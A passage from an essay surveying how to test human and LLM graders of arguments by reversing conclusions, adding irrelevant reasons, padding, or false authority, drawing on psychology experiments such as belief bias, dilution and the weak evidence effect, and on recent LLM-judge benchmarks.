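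Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right candidate is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each candidate is now right in one copy and wrong in the other, so a model that looks only at the candidates gets exactly half the items right. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%. They conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

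That is a fair description of this version of BERT, but BERT might have learned more from better data. The task's creators had added reversed items to the training data of simpler models, which then did no better than guessing.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used the set with negated claims to test models that had no training on the task. Each model's answer was the candidate that made the whole text more probable. The best model, RoBERTa-large, was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for people.

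Recent models do far better on the original items. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B had a macro-F1 of .908 and Qwen3-32B had .876, each after seeing four worked examples. Four examples are too few to teach a model which words predict the right answer, but the items have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. *ArgBench* used only the original claims, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models would switch candidates when a claim is negated. The models probably would in most cases, since the relevant facts are simple.

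### Reversing an answer or a criterion

An LLM judge often has to decide whether a text meets a criterion. This is also a relation, here between the text and the criterion, so the verdict should change when either is reversed. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested both reversals on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A criterion might require the answer to name a standard drug and the correct starting dose. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

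To reverse the answers, the researchers had another small model, Mistral-7B, write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge scored the two separately. Across 493 pairs, its verdicts were as follows:

| Verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Right about both answers | 37.7% |
| Criterion met by both | 21.7% |
| Criterion met by neither | 22.7% |
| Wrong about both answers | 17.8% |

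The judge reversed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Across all rows, it passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. So the content of the answers affected its verdicts, but weakly.

Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they accept that badly written answers or ambiguous criteria may have contributed to the judge's errors. They also ran the models at a temperature of 1 and report no noise floor, so some of the wrong reversals may be due to chance.

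To reverse the criteria, they took 1,000 conversations with answers by two other models, Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B rewrite each criterion to require the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. I think these figures are weaker evidence against the judge than the 37.7%, even though they look worse. Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, which accounted for 82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's. An answer can fail both criteria if the new one isn't the exact negation of the old one. For example, if the original asks for the correct dose and the reversed version asks for an incorrect dose, an answer that doesn't mention a dose meets neither, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. A tester who replaces "the sentence should be longer" with "the sentence should be shorter" runs into the same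 problem.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria without the answers, which is equivalent to showing a classifier only the conclusion. Balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this accuracy would be expected even with a good judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a good judge would reject more answers on those. The reversals were an attempt to rule out this explanation.

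A judge may also lean towards one verdict regardless of what it reads. When Ajjour and colleagues asked Mistral-22B whether one argument was better or worse than another, it answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 comparisons. Such a judge will fail many reversal tests even if it can sometimes tell which argument is stronger. Stronger models should do better at both tasks, but nobody seems to have published results for a frontier judge on Bagaria and colleagues' reversals.

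### Belief bias in people

Reversing a conclusion usually also changes how believable it is. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, separated the effects of belief and logic in three experiments with British students. Each problem contained a syllogism, which is a deductive argument with two premises, usually inside a short passage in the style of a news article. One pair of premises was:

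- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is obviously true. Swapping "addictive things" and "cigarettes" in the premises makes the believable conclusion the valid one. The students had to assume that the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage who said that it did:

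| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

With premises like the ones above, students in the first experiment accepted the valid conclusion 46% of the time and the invalid one 92% of the time. A group in the second experiment who saw only the premises showed the same pattern, so the passages did not cause it. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage, but belief still had a large effect.

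Logic also mattered, especially when the conclusion was unbelievable. One explanation is that people uncritically accept conclusions they agree with and check the reasoning when they disagree. The students' accounts of their reasoning partly fit this. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. But Evans and colleagues offer other explanations. For example, students may have thought a conclusion was acceptable as long as the premises didn't contradict it.

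In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues consider the contrast between logic and belief unnecessary in probabilistic theories of reasoning. Readers are right to doubt premises that imply something absurd. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes are not addictive, so a reader who knows that all cigarettes are addictive should conclude that a premise is false. But Evans and colleagues told the students to assume the premises were true, and doubting them wouldn't explain why so many students accepted invalid arguments.

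Everyday arguments are rarely valid in this strict sense. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, asked students what they believed about spanking and television violence, then had them judge whether the reason in a one-sentence argument supported its claim. One argument said that television violence causes real violence because children who watch violent shows often comment on them. That reason is irrelevant to the claim, whatever a student believes about television violence.

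Wolfe and Kurby used two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of sound arguments that a student accepts and F the share of unsound ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the student is better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and a higher C means that the student rejects more arguments of both kinds. For example, a student who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones has the same d′, 1.09, as one who accepts 60% and 20%. Their values of C are −0.29 and 0.29.

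In the first experiment, the students' beliefs didn't predict d′, but students rejected more arguments when they disagreed with the claim. Two further experiments replicated both results. So people can be biased against a conclusion and still be just as good at telling which arguments for it are sound.

Deletion tests compare two arguments for the same conclusion, so a grader can pass every one and still be unfair to one side of a debate. Suppose a grader adds two points to every argument that condemns eating animal products. It adds them to the egg argument both before and after a tester deletes P2, so the score drops by as much as it would without the bias.

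The syllogism experiments can't predict who will show belief bias with informal arguments. Wolfe and Kurby cite a 2012 study by Thompson and Evans in which people's belief bias in formal reasoning did not predict their bias with informal arguments, although the bias is common in both. Wolfe and Kurby also mention a study in which people rated arguments about abortion higher when they agreed with the claim.

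People's beliefs can affect their ratings of an argument more than its quality does. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* describes an experiment that measured participants' beliefs about eight claims and had them rate good and bad arguments on those topics. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with an argument affected its rating roughly three times as much as its quality did. The ratio depends on the materials, since quality would presumably have mattered more if the bad arguments had been worse. But it suggests that a grader trained to imitate such ratings would learn more about people's opinions than about support.

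### Belief bias in LLM judges

A test of belief bias in an LLM judge needs good and bad arguments both for conclusions that the judge accepts and for conclusions that it rejects. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first half of this design. They had language models apply written rules to cases, such as policies, contracts and basketball transactions, and checked whether the models stated all the grounds for their decisions. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One rejects it because of a missed deadline, although a valid waiver applied. The other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

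On average, 40.2% of the correct responses had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. Zhao and colleagues then had 18 existing LLM judges and reward models score correct responses. The best achieved an AUROC of 57.26%. This means it would score a randomly chosen correct response with complete grounds above one with incomplete grounds about 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

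This resembles the students' acceptance of invalid arguments for believable conclusions, but it isn't proof of belief bias. The graders may be bad at noticing missing grounds, whatever the conclusion. Separating the two explanations would also require testing whether the graders give lower scores to well-argued responses when they disagree with the decision.

The standard also required more than sufficient support. If a claim fails on two separate conditions, showing that it fails on one is enough to reject it, but a response that stopped there could still count as incomplete. A grader that judged only support would be right not to penalise that response, although the LLM judges' instructions explained the stricter standard. The labels came from a partly automated process that agreed with human experts on 87% of responses. A reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on these labels reached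 69%, so the responses contained clues that the existing graders had missed.

### Two kinds of reversal

There are two ways to turn an argument around, and they call for opposite results. A tester can keep the premises and reverse only the conclusion, which should sink the score. Or the tester can write an equally good case for the other side, which should leave the score about the same. For the egg argument, such a case might be:

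- Q1: Eggs from caged hens are the only good source of protein that many families can afford.
- Q2: It is not wrong to buy food that many families depend on.
- Conclusion: Buying eggs from caged hens is not wrong.

Confusing the two edits can make a bad grader look good. If a grader scores the case for buying eggs much lower than the original, a tester might think it detected the reversed conclusion, when the low score may only reflect a bias against buying eggs. A tester might also call a grader even-handed for giving P1 to P4 the same score with either conclusion, when the score doesn't depend on the conclusion at all.

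The test with an equally good opposing case has a further difficulty, which is that nobody can be sure the two cases are equally good. Q2 is open to obvious objections, and a fair grader might give the case a 7 and the original an 8. A tester can get around this by scoring both sets of premises with both conclusions. The table shows invented scores for four graders:

| Premises | Conclusion | Tracks support | Ignores the conclusion | Scores only the conclusion | Tracks support with belief bias |
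|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P4 | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| P1 to P4 | Not wrong | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Q1 and Q2 | Wrong | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Q1 and Q2 | Not wrong | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

Let a be the drop in score when the conclusion of the original argument is reversed, and b the drop when the conclusion of the opposing case is reversed. The average drop, (a + b)/2, measures how much the score depends on the match between premises and conclusion. For the grader that tracks support, a is 8 − 2 = 6 and b is 7 − 2 = 5, so the average is 5.5. The average is 0 for the grader that ignores the conclusion. It is also 0 for the grader that scores only the conclusion, because its drops of 5 and −5 cancel out. The biased grader adds a point when the conclusion is "wrong" and subtracts one when it is "not wrong", so its drops are 8 and 3, which still average 5.5.

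Half the difference between the drops, (a − b)/2, shows the bias. It is 2.5 for the biased grader and 0.5 for the one that merely tracks support. The 0.5 arises because the original argument is slightly better than the opposing case, so a tester who wants to measure bias still needs cases of about equal strength. For the average drop, the tester only needs each set of premises to support its own conclusion more than the opposite one, which is much easier for people to agree on.

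Niven and Kao's negated claims work similarly but change one premise at a time. The first experiment by Evans and colleagues also had a similar design, combining two sets of premises with two conclusions. Averaged over the four kinds of problem, making an argument valid raised acceptance by 19 percentage points, and making its conclusion believable raised it by 65.

Real biases may be less regular than the invented one. In all three of those experiments, belief affected invalid arguments more than valid ones. Also, a score already near one end of the scale can't move much further in that direction. Both can distort the average drop, so a tester should report all four scores along with the average.

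A large average drop is also easy to achieve. According to P2, causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is wrong, so a grader can lower the score after the reversal just by noticing that "not wrong" contradicts it. The experiments with mathematical solutions suggest that graders can be much better at detecting contradictions than gaps. Widening the conclusion to "Buying any animal product is wrong" is a harder test, because P1 to P4 don't contradict it, but premises about caged hens aren't enough to establish it. The same kind of leap appears in the student's move from playing the guitar to a claim about everybody, and in the stretched scientific claims that Chen and colleagues used, most of which LLM judges missed.

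## What happens when irrelevant reasons are added?

An irrelevant reason makes an argument longer but gives its conclusion no more support, so a score for support should not change. A score for overall quality may reasonably fall a little, because the argument is less focused and the writer seems not to know which considerations matter. A rise in either score is worrying because it suggests that the grader gives credit for the number of reasons, or just the number of words.

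Adding an irrelevant reason is a harder test than adding an aside, such as the earlier sentence about egg cartons. The writer presents the reason as part of the case, often with a word like "moreover" or "because". A grader could ignore every aside and still give credit to anything that looks like a reason.

### Two additions to the egg argument

Suppose a tester adds "People have eaten eggs for thousands of years" to P1 to P4. The age of the habit doesn't help show that buying eggs from caged hens is wrong. Some readers will take the new premise as a mild reason against that conclusion, since it appeals to tradition. Support should therefore stay the same or fall slightly.

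A grader that gives too much weight to tradition could still pass this test, because here tradition counts against the conclusion. The tester should therefore also add the sentence to the opposing case, Q1 and Q2, which concludes that buying the eggs is not wrong. A large rise in that case's score would suggest that the grader overweights tradition, but a small rise is debatable, since some people think a practice's long survival is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

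The other addition restates P1: "Hens in cages endure severe suffering for most of their lives." A grader instructed to treat the stated premises as true already counts P1 as true, so its score shouldn't change. A grader without that instruction may rate P1 as uncertain, but the same writer repeating it shouldn't raise that rating.

Double counting would have a modest effect. In the earlier example without P4, a reader with a credence of 0.9 in P1 had a credence of about 0.75 in the conclusion. If the reader mistakes the restatement for a second, independent and equally convincing source, their credence in P1 might rise to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The probability that all three premises are true is then 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.71, and the credence in the conclusion rises to about 0.80. This might raise the score by half a point on a 10-point scale, a difference that noise could easily hide in a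 single pair of scores.

People make this mistake with sources. In four experiments, they were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one primary source as when the reports had independent sources. They did this even right after saying that independent sources would be more believable.

Claims of authority complicate the predictions, because a citation can make a premise more acceptable without making it support the conclusion any better:

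| Addition to P1 to P4 | Support, if the premises are taken as true | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| "People have eaten eggs for thousands of years" | Same or slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| P1 in other words | Same | Slightly lower |
| "Studies show that" before P1, with no study named | Same | About the same |
| An invented study cited for P1 | Same | Same or lower |
| A real, relevant study cited for P1 | Same | Higher |

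The tester can compare an irrelevant addition with a relevant one of similar length, because a grader that marks down every longer text would pass a test that only looks for a rise. For example, the tester can take the argument without P2 and add either P2, which has nine words, or the sentence about tradition, which has eight. Suppose a grader gives the incomplete argument 5.5, the version with P2 7.0 and the version with tradition 6.8. Its selectivity, the gain from P2 minus the gain from the tradition sentence, is only 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. If the version with tradition had scored 5.4, selectivity would have been 1.6.

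### Empty reasons at the photocopier

The most famous evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share who agreed, with the number of people asked:

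| Favor | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small favors, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for big favors it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script in which any reason is good enough for a small favor, but pay attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

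For small favors, the effect is the difference between 14 people agreeing and 9. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates this difference as 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. When small and large favors are combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. Gelman considers the study too noisy to be useful. Langer and colleagues did predict the pattern and plan the comparison, which counts in the study's favor, but the man who ran half of the sessions knew what they expected to find.

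Later studies give the result little support. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), by Valerie Folkes, reports three further experiments at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they evidently listened to the reason. The other two did not reproduce the original result, although their conditions were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than popular accounts attribute to them.

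*Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) describes a rerun with 129 students in which people who enjoy hard thinking gave way as often as those who don't. A 2018 trial added a reason to text messages that reminded teenagers to wear an activity monitor. According to Irrational Labs, a behavioral science consultancy, opening the message with "Because your participation is precious" made no reliable difference to how long they wore it.

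None of these studies measured what people thought of the reasons. Someone might find "because I have to make copies" ridiculous and still let a stranger copy five pages, because it takes a minute and the stranger sounded polite. Even a successful replication would therefore show only that an empty reason can make people more willing to do a favor, not that they would give an argument a higher score for containing one.

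### Irrelevant mathematics and quality ratings

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence containing an equation, taken from an unrelated paper, to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. Neither abstract mentioned anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

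The equation raised the rating by an average of 4.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The effect varied by field. Ratings rose by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, and by 13.9 among a small group with other degrees, such as education. Among the 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, ratings fell by 1.3 points, which is compatible with no effect. Eriksson suggests that people who can't evaluate an equation give it the benefit of the doubt, but notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields.

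This study is closer to grading arguments than the photocopier study was, though a research abstract is not a moral argument. A similar test for moral arguments might add a sentence full of philosophical terms that has nothing to do with the case. The Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire on moral judgment, includes meaningless but impressive-sounding items for a similar reason.

Similar findings have not always held up. The replication catalogue kept by FORRT, an open-science organization, lists one replication each for *Blinded with science*, in which trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive, and *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, which studied irrelevant scientific detail in explanations. Both replications failed. But in the replication of the second study, people didn't clearly prefer good explanations to bad ones either, so it may not have been sensitive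 enough to detect the effect of irrelevant detail.

### When extra information weakens a case

Other experiments found that irrelevant information weakens people's judgments. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported this dilution effect in 1981. Their participants made less extreme predictions about a person when they received irrelevant facts along with diagnostic ones, meaning facts that helped to predict the answer. In one task, social work students judged how likely a client was to be a child abuser, and neutral facts about the client weakened the effect of the worrying ones.

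If graders do the same, adding the sentence about tradition to the egg argument will lower its score for support, even though P1 to P4 are as strong as before. Dilution has several possible explanations, and not all of them imply that the person judging made a mistake.

- **Conversation.** In ordinary conversation, people expect whatever someone tells them to be relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes dilution partly to this habit. If that is right, telling graders that some statements may be irrelevant should reduce it.
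- **Typicality.** Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that supposedly neutral facts change how well a person seems to fit a category. A fact that makes the client seem less like a typical abuser weakens the prediction, while one that makes the client seem more typical can strengthen it. The added facts were then never neutral to the people reading them.
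- **Missing information.** The error may lie in the judgment made without the extra fact. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* used simple perceptual stimuli and asked for likelihood ratios, so that it was possible to check each judgment and not just compare them. People may fill in missing evidence to match the evidence they have, which makes the first judgment too extreme. The neutral fact then corrects it.

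If a grader gives an argument a lower score after an irrelevant reason is added, it may have scored the longer version too low or the shorter one too high. Someone testing the grader can't tell which score is wrong just by comparing them.

### Weak reasons that lower belief

A reason that gives even weak support to a conclusion should never make it seem less likely. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found in 2011 that such a reason can lower people's estimates of the conclusion's likelihood. In an example from Brown University (2011), people estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Those who first read that a Senate bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who didn't. Yet other people who judged the tax credit separately saw it as evidence that adoption would increase.

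The effect also appeared in people's bets. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes a study in which 98 people considered whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010. They chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won, so the bet was worth more on average to anyone who thought the Republicans had more than a one in three chance. People who had read that a newspaper endorsed one Republican candidate in a close race were less likely to bet on a Republican victory.

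Fernbach and colleagues think people concentrate on the reason they have just been given and forget the others. A person who is asked about electric cars might think of fuel prices and better batteries, but one who has just read about a $250 tax credit thinks about how small the credit is.

Commenters on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the study, offered a more charitable explanation. People who argue for something usually give their best evidence, so weak evidence suggests that nothing stronger exists. According to the abstract quoted in the post, one of the five experiments ruled this explanation out.

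A later experiment supports it, at least when the evidence comes from someone with an obvious motive. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see the sticks showed them one. The contestant would win if people judged the sticks long. A 6-inch stick is longer than the midpoint, so on its own it is weak evidence that the average is above 5 inches. But if the contestant chose the longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches and could be much shorter. Other participants saw a stick from a contestant who wanted them to judge the sticks short.

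Before judging, participants said which stick they expected a contestant to show from another set. Among the 485 who expected the strongest one, weak evidence lowered belief in the contestant's side to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Weak evidence had no effect on the other 238, whose belief averaged 50.1. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought, though both passed the attention checks. Barnett and colleagues don't think their explanation rules out the one based on forgotten causes.

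A grader could reason in the same way about the writer of a moral argument. If the only reason given against buying the eggs were that the cartons are ugly, the grader might suspect that there was no better one and become more confident that buying them is fine. That would be sensible, but it would be a poor basis for scoring support, which depends only on the reasons given. There is less cause for this suspicion in the full egg argument because it includes the strong reasons.

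### Why people reward padding and punish it

Adding weak reasons to strong ones can also make the whole list less persuasive. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" Reasons*, showed 34 smokers either a government agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two strongest. On a 7-point scale, smokers rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 on average after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. Those who saw only two also rated the consequences as more severe, 6.39 against 4.80. The severity result isn't surprising, because the question asked how serious "these consequences" were, and smelly clothes are less serious than a heart attack. But averaging the reasons doesn't make sense when deciding whether to quit, because smelly clothes don't make a heart attack any less likely.

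In a second experiment, 107 students had stronger intentions to vote after reading three reasons than after reading ten (6.25 against 5.54). The samples were small, and only about 7% of the invited students responded, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers asked another 34 people which anti-smoking list they would use to persuade others, and 88% chose the longer one. People may therefore pad their arguments even if they would find the padded versions less persuasive themselves.

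Whether padding makes an argument more or less persuasive seems to depend partly on how closely people read it. Weaver and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1984, in which students read either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for introducing a comprehensive exam. Students who might have to take the exam the following year found the three strong arguments more persuasive, but those who thought it was ten years away were more persuaded by the nine specious ones.

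Petty and Cacioppo explain this as a trade-off in which people who lack the motivation or ability to examine an argument rely more on cues such as how many reasons it gives. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule of thumb that makes long messages more persuasive for these people and gives argument quality little influence. More careful readers notice the weak reasons and may average them with the strong ones or decide that the writer is unreliable.

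Weaver and colleagues found some evidence of this difference in a study of reasons to exercise. Students who enjoy thinking hard had stronger intentions to exercise after three reasons than after ten (4.99 vs. 3.66). Students who don't had slightly weaker intentions after three than after ten (4.21 vs. 4.62), but this could be chance. The comparison is tentative because the study had only 54 students.

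All of these experiments measured persuasion or intentions, and a person can be persuaded by an argument without thinking it well supported. Still, they are a reason to expect different human graders to make different errors. A crowd worker hurrying through hundreds of comparisons may score padded arguments too high, while an expert who reads every sentence may score them too low. Averaging their scores could hide both errors.

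### Nonsense essays

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers and colleagues at Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test, invited experts to write essays that would get the wrong score from the company's essay-scoring program, e-rater. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One of the most successful essays repeated the same few paragraphs dozens of times.

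In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator. It took up to three keywords and produced an essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences full of long words. A commercial scoring program gave one of these essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6.

The programs had learned which features usually go with good essays, such as length and advanced vocabulary, and a nonsense essay can have all of them. But if the whole essay is nonsense, we can't tell from the score which feature raised it. Adding one irrelevant sentence to a sound argument is a milder test with a more specific result. Both sets of tests are now historical, and their results don't carry over to graders that can follow a text's meaning.

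### Padding and false authority with LLM judges

LLM judges in 2026 still differ in how they respond to padding, as the earlier results on length showed. *Judging the Judges* warns that a correction designed for one company's models may not work on another's. Before any correction, its judges' preference for heavily formatted text ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on its measure of bias. A tester should therefore add an irrelevant reason as an ordinary sentence, because the formatting of a new bullet point could itself change the score.

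Repetition gives a cleaner test than comparing longer and shorter answers, because it adds no information. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) took 23 answers containing numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, did so only 8.7% of the time, and there is little reason to expect today's best judges to do worse. But a judge that notices a whole list appearing twice might still miss a single premise, such as P1, restated in different words.

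False authority may be harder to resist, because a judge often can't check whether a source exists. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias as relying too heavily on prestigious sources, or on phrases such as "studies show" and "experts believe", while neglecting the text's logic and relevance. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) includes irrelevant or fabricated references in its definition. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) added fake references to answers and found that these could sway both people and language models, though some judges resisted better than others.

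A judge's instructions can make the problem worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that if the instructions reward an answer for providing citations, a system can satisfy them with fake ones. An instruction to reward an argument for "giving several reasons" would similarly reward irrelevant reasons. It would be better to ask the judge whether each reason, if true, makes the conclusion more acceptable.

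A tester can also add a label that suggests authority but gives no reason for the conclusion. *BiasScope* describes judges that change their scores when a text is labeled as polished by experts or as a third draft. For the egg argument, the label might be "A panel of ethicists revised this argument". This has nothing to do with hens or eggs, so the support score should be the same with and without it.

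These tests used general answers, and experiments that add irrelevant details to moral scenarios mostly collect verdicts on acts instead of scores for arguments. The evidence therefore suggests that strong judges can ignore obvious padding, but it doesn't show whether they would ignore an irrelevant moral reason that sounds serious. An appeal to authority is also less clearly irrelevant in ethics than the other additions. If someone writes "Most ethicists agree that causing severe suffering for a minor benefit is wrong", some philosophers would count the agreement as evidence for P2, while others doubt that anyone should adopt a moral view on another person's word. A tester can avoid that dispute by telling the grader to accept P2 in both versions, since evidence for P2 should then make no difference to the score.

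## How do people respond when moral arguments are altered?

The Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire on moral judgment, includes meaningless items to detect people who choose moral considerations by how they sound. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes the original test, which first appeared in 1974, and a revised version. Respondents read a dilemma, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. They then rate the importance of twelve short questions that someone might consider in deciding, and rank the top four.

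The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The original score is the share of these points that goes to "postconventional" questions, roughly those that appeal to principles a whole society could share rather than to self-interest or existing rules. The newer score also gives credit for rejecting the simpler questions.

The original test contains five meaningless items, which have complicated syntax or a lofty tone. An invented example in the same style is "Does the ownership of grain transcend the dialectic of hunger?" A respondent who ranks two of these items first gets 8 points, which is enough to be excluded under the original rules. The revised rules exclude only respondents with more than 10 points.

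It is harder to establish how often people choose the meaningless items. In a sample of 200 students, the original checks excluded 23% and the revised checks 4%, but both figures include people who answered at random, left too much blank or rated nearly everything the same. Rest and colleagues say that most exclusions over the years came from a different check, for people whose rankings contradict their ratings.

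A tester could use the same method on human graders by mixing some impressive-sounding nonsense into each batch of arguments and excluding anyone who scores it highly. But strict exclusions can change the mix of people left in the sample. The original checks removed 58% of the ninth graders and only 8% of the graduate and professional students.

The best-known criticism of the test came in 1983, when Nicholas Emler and two colleagues argued that it measures liberalism rather than moral development. Rest and colleagues reply that scores on the revised test correlate at 0.50 with opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech, and at 0.51 after controlling for religious fundamentalism and political identity. This reply is only partly convincing, because they measured political identity with a single five-point question, which probably misses many political differences.

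Rest and colleagues also doubt that people can explain how they reach moral judgments. They note that Lawrence Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while Carol Gilligan's talked like feminists. If they are right, asking graders why they gave an argument a 7 won't reliably reveal whether the support for its conclusion affected the score. Changing the argument and collecting new scores is a better test.

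### When people already agree

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One seemed to show that it does and the other that it doesn't. Some of the students supported the death penalty and others opposed it. As Lord and colleagues had predicted, both groups found the results and procedures that confirmed their own beliefs more convincing.

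For the experiment, the researchers made two versions of the studies that were as similar as possible except for which side the results favored. Ditto (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, calls this matched information. The design is close to keeping an argument's premises and reversing its conclusion, though the students were judging research on a factual question, not moral arguments.

A difference in ratings doesn't prove that the students were irrational. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and thinks that half of all studies on the subject are sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 50% of the time. If a study finds deterrence, the probability that it is sound should rise to

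0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 62%,

because a sound study would find deterrence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it finds no deterrence, the probability should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%. So even an ideal reader would trust the two studies differently.

This defense doesn't work for support scores, because the grader has to assume that the premises are true, as the students in the syllogism experiments had to.

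Lord and colleagues are also known for claiming that reading mixed evidence pushes the two sides further apart, but that claim has held up less well than their finding about ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues and again found substantial bias in how people judged the essays. They also found some polarization, at least in how people said their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that people sometimes move from a moderate to a more extreme view after reading mixed evidence, but not often. The bias in ratings matters more for testing graders, because a grader can misjudge an argument without changing their mind about the issue.

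The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann came closer to reversing the conclusion of a moral argument. In their experiments, agreement affected ratings about three times as much as quality did. PsyPost describes a third experiment, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, that included arguments with inconsistent evidence, part of it supporting the claim and the rest opposing it. On each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by different conclusions.

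Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Sentence order can't easily explain this, because it would have to affect the two groups in opposite ways. A grader who scored only support should have given both versions similarly low scores.

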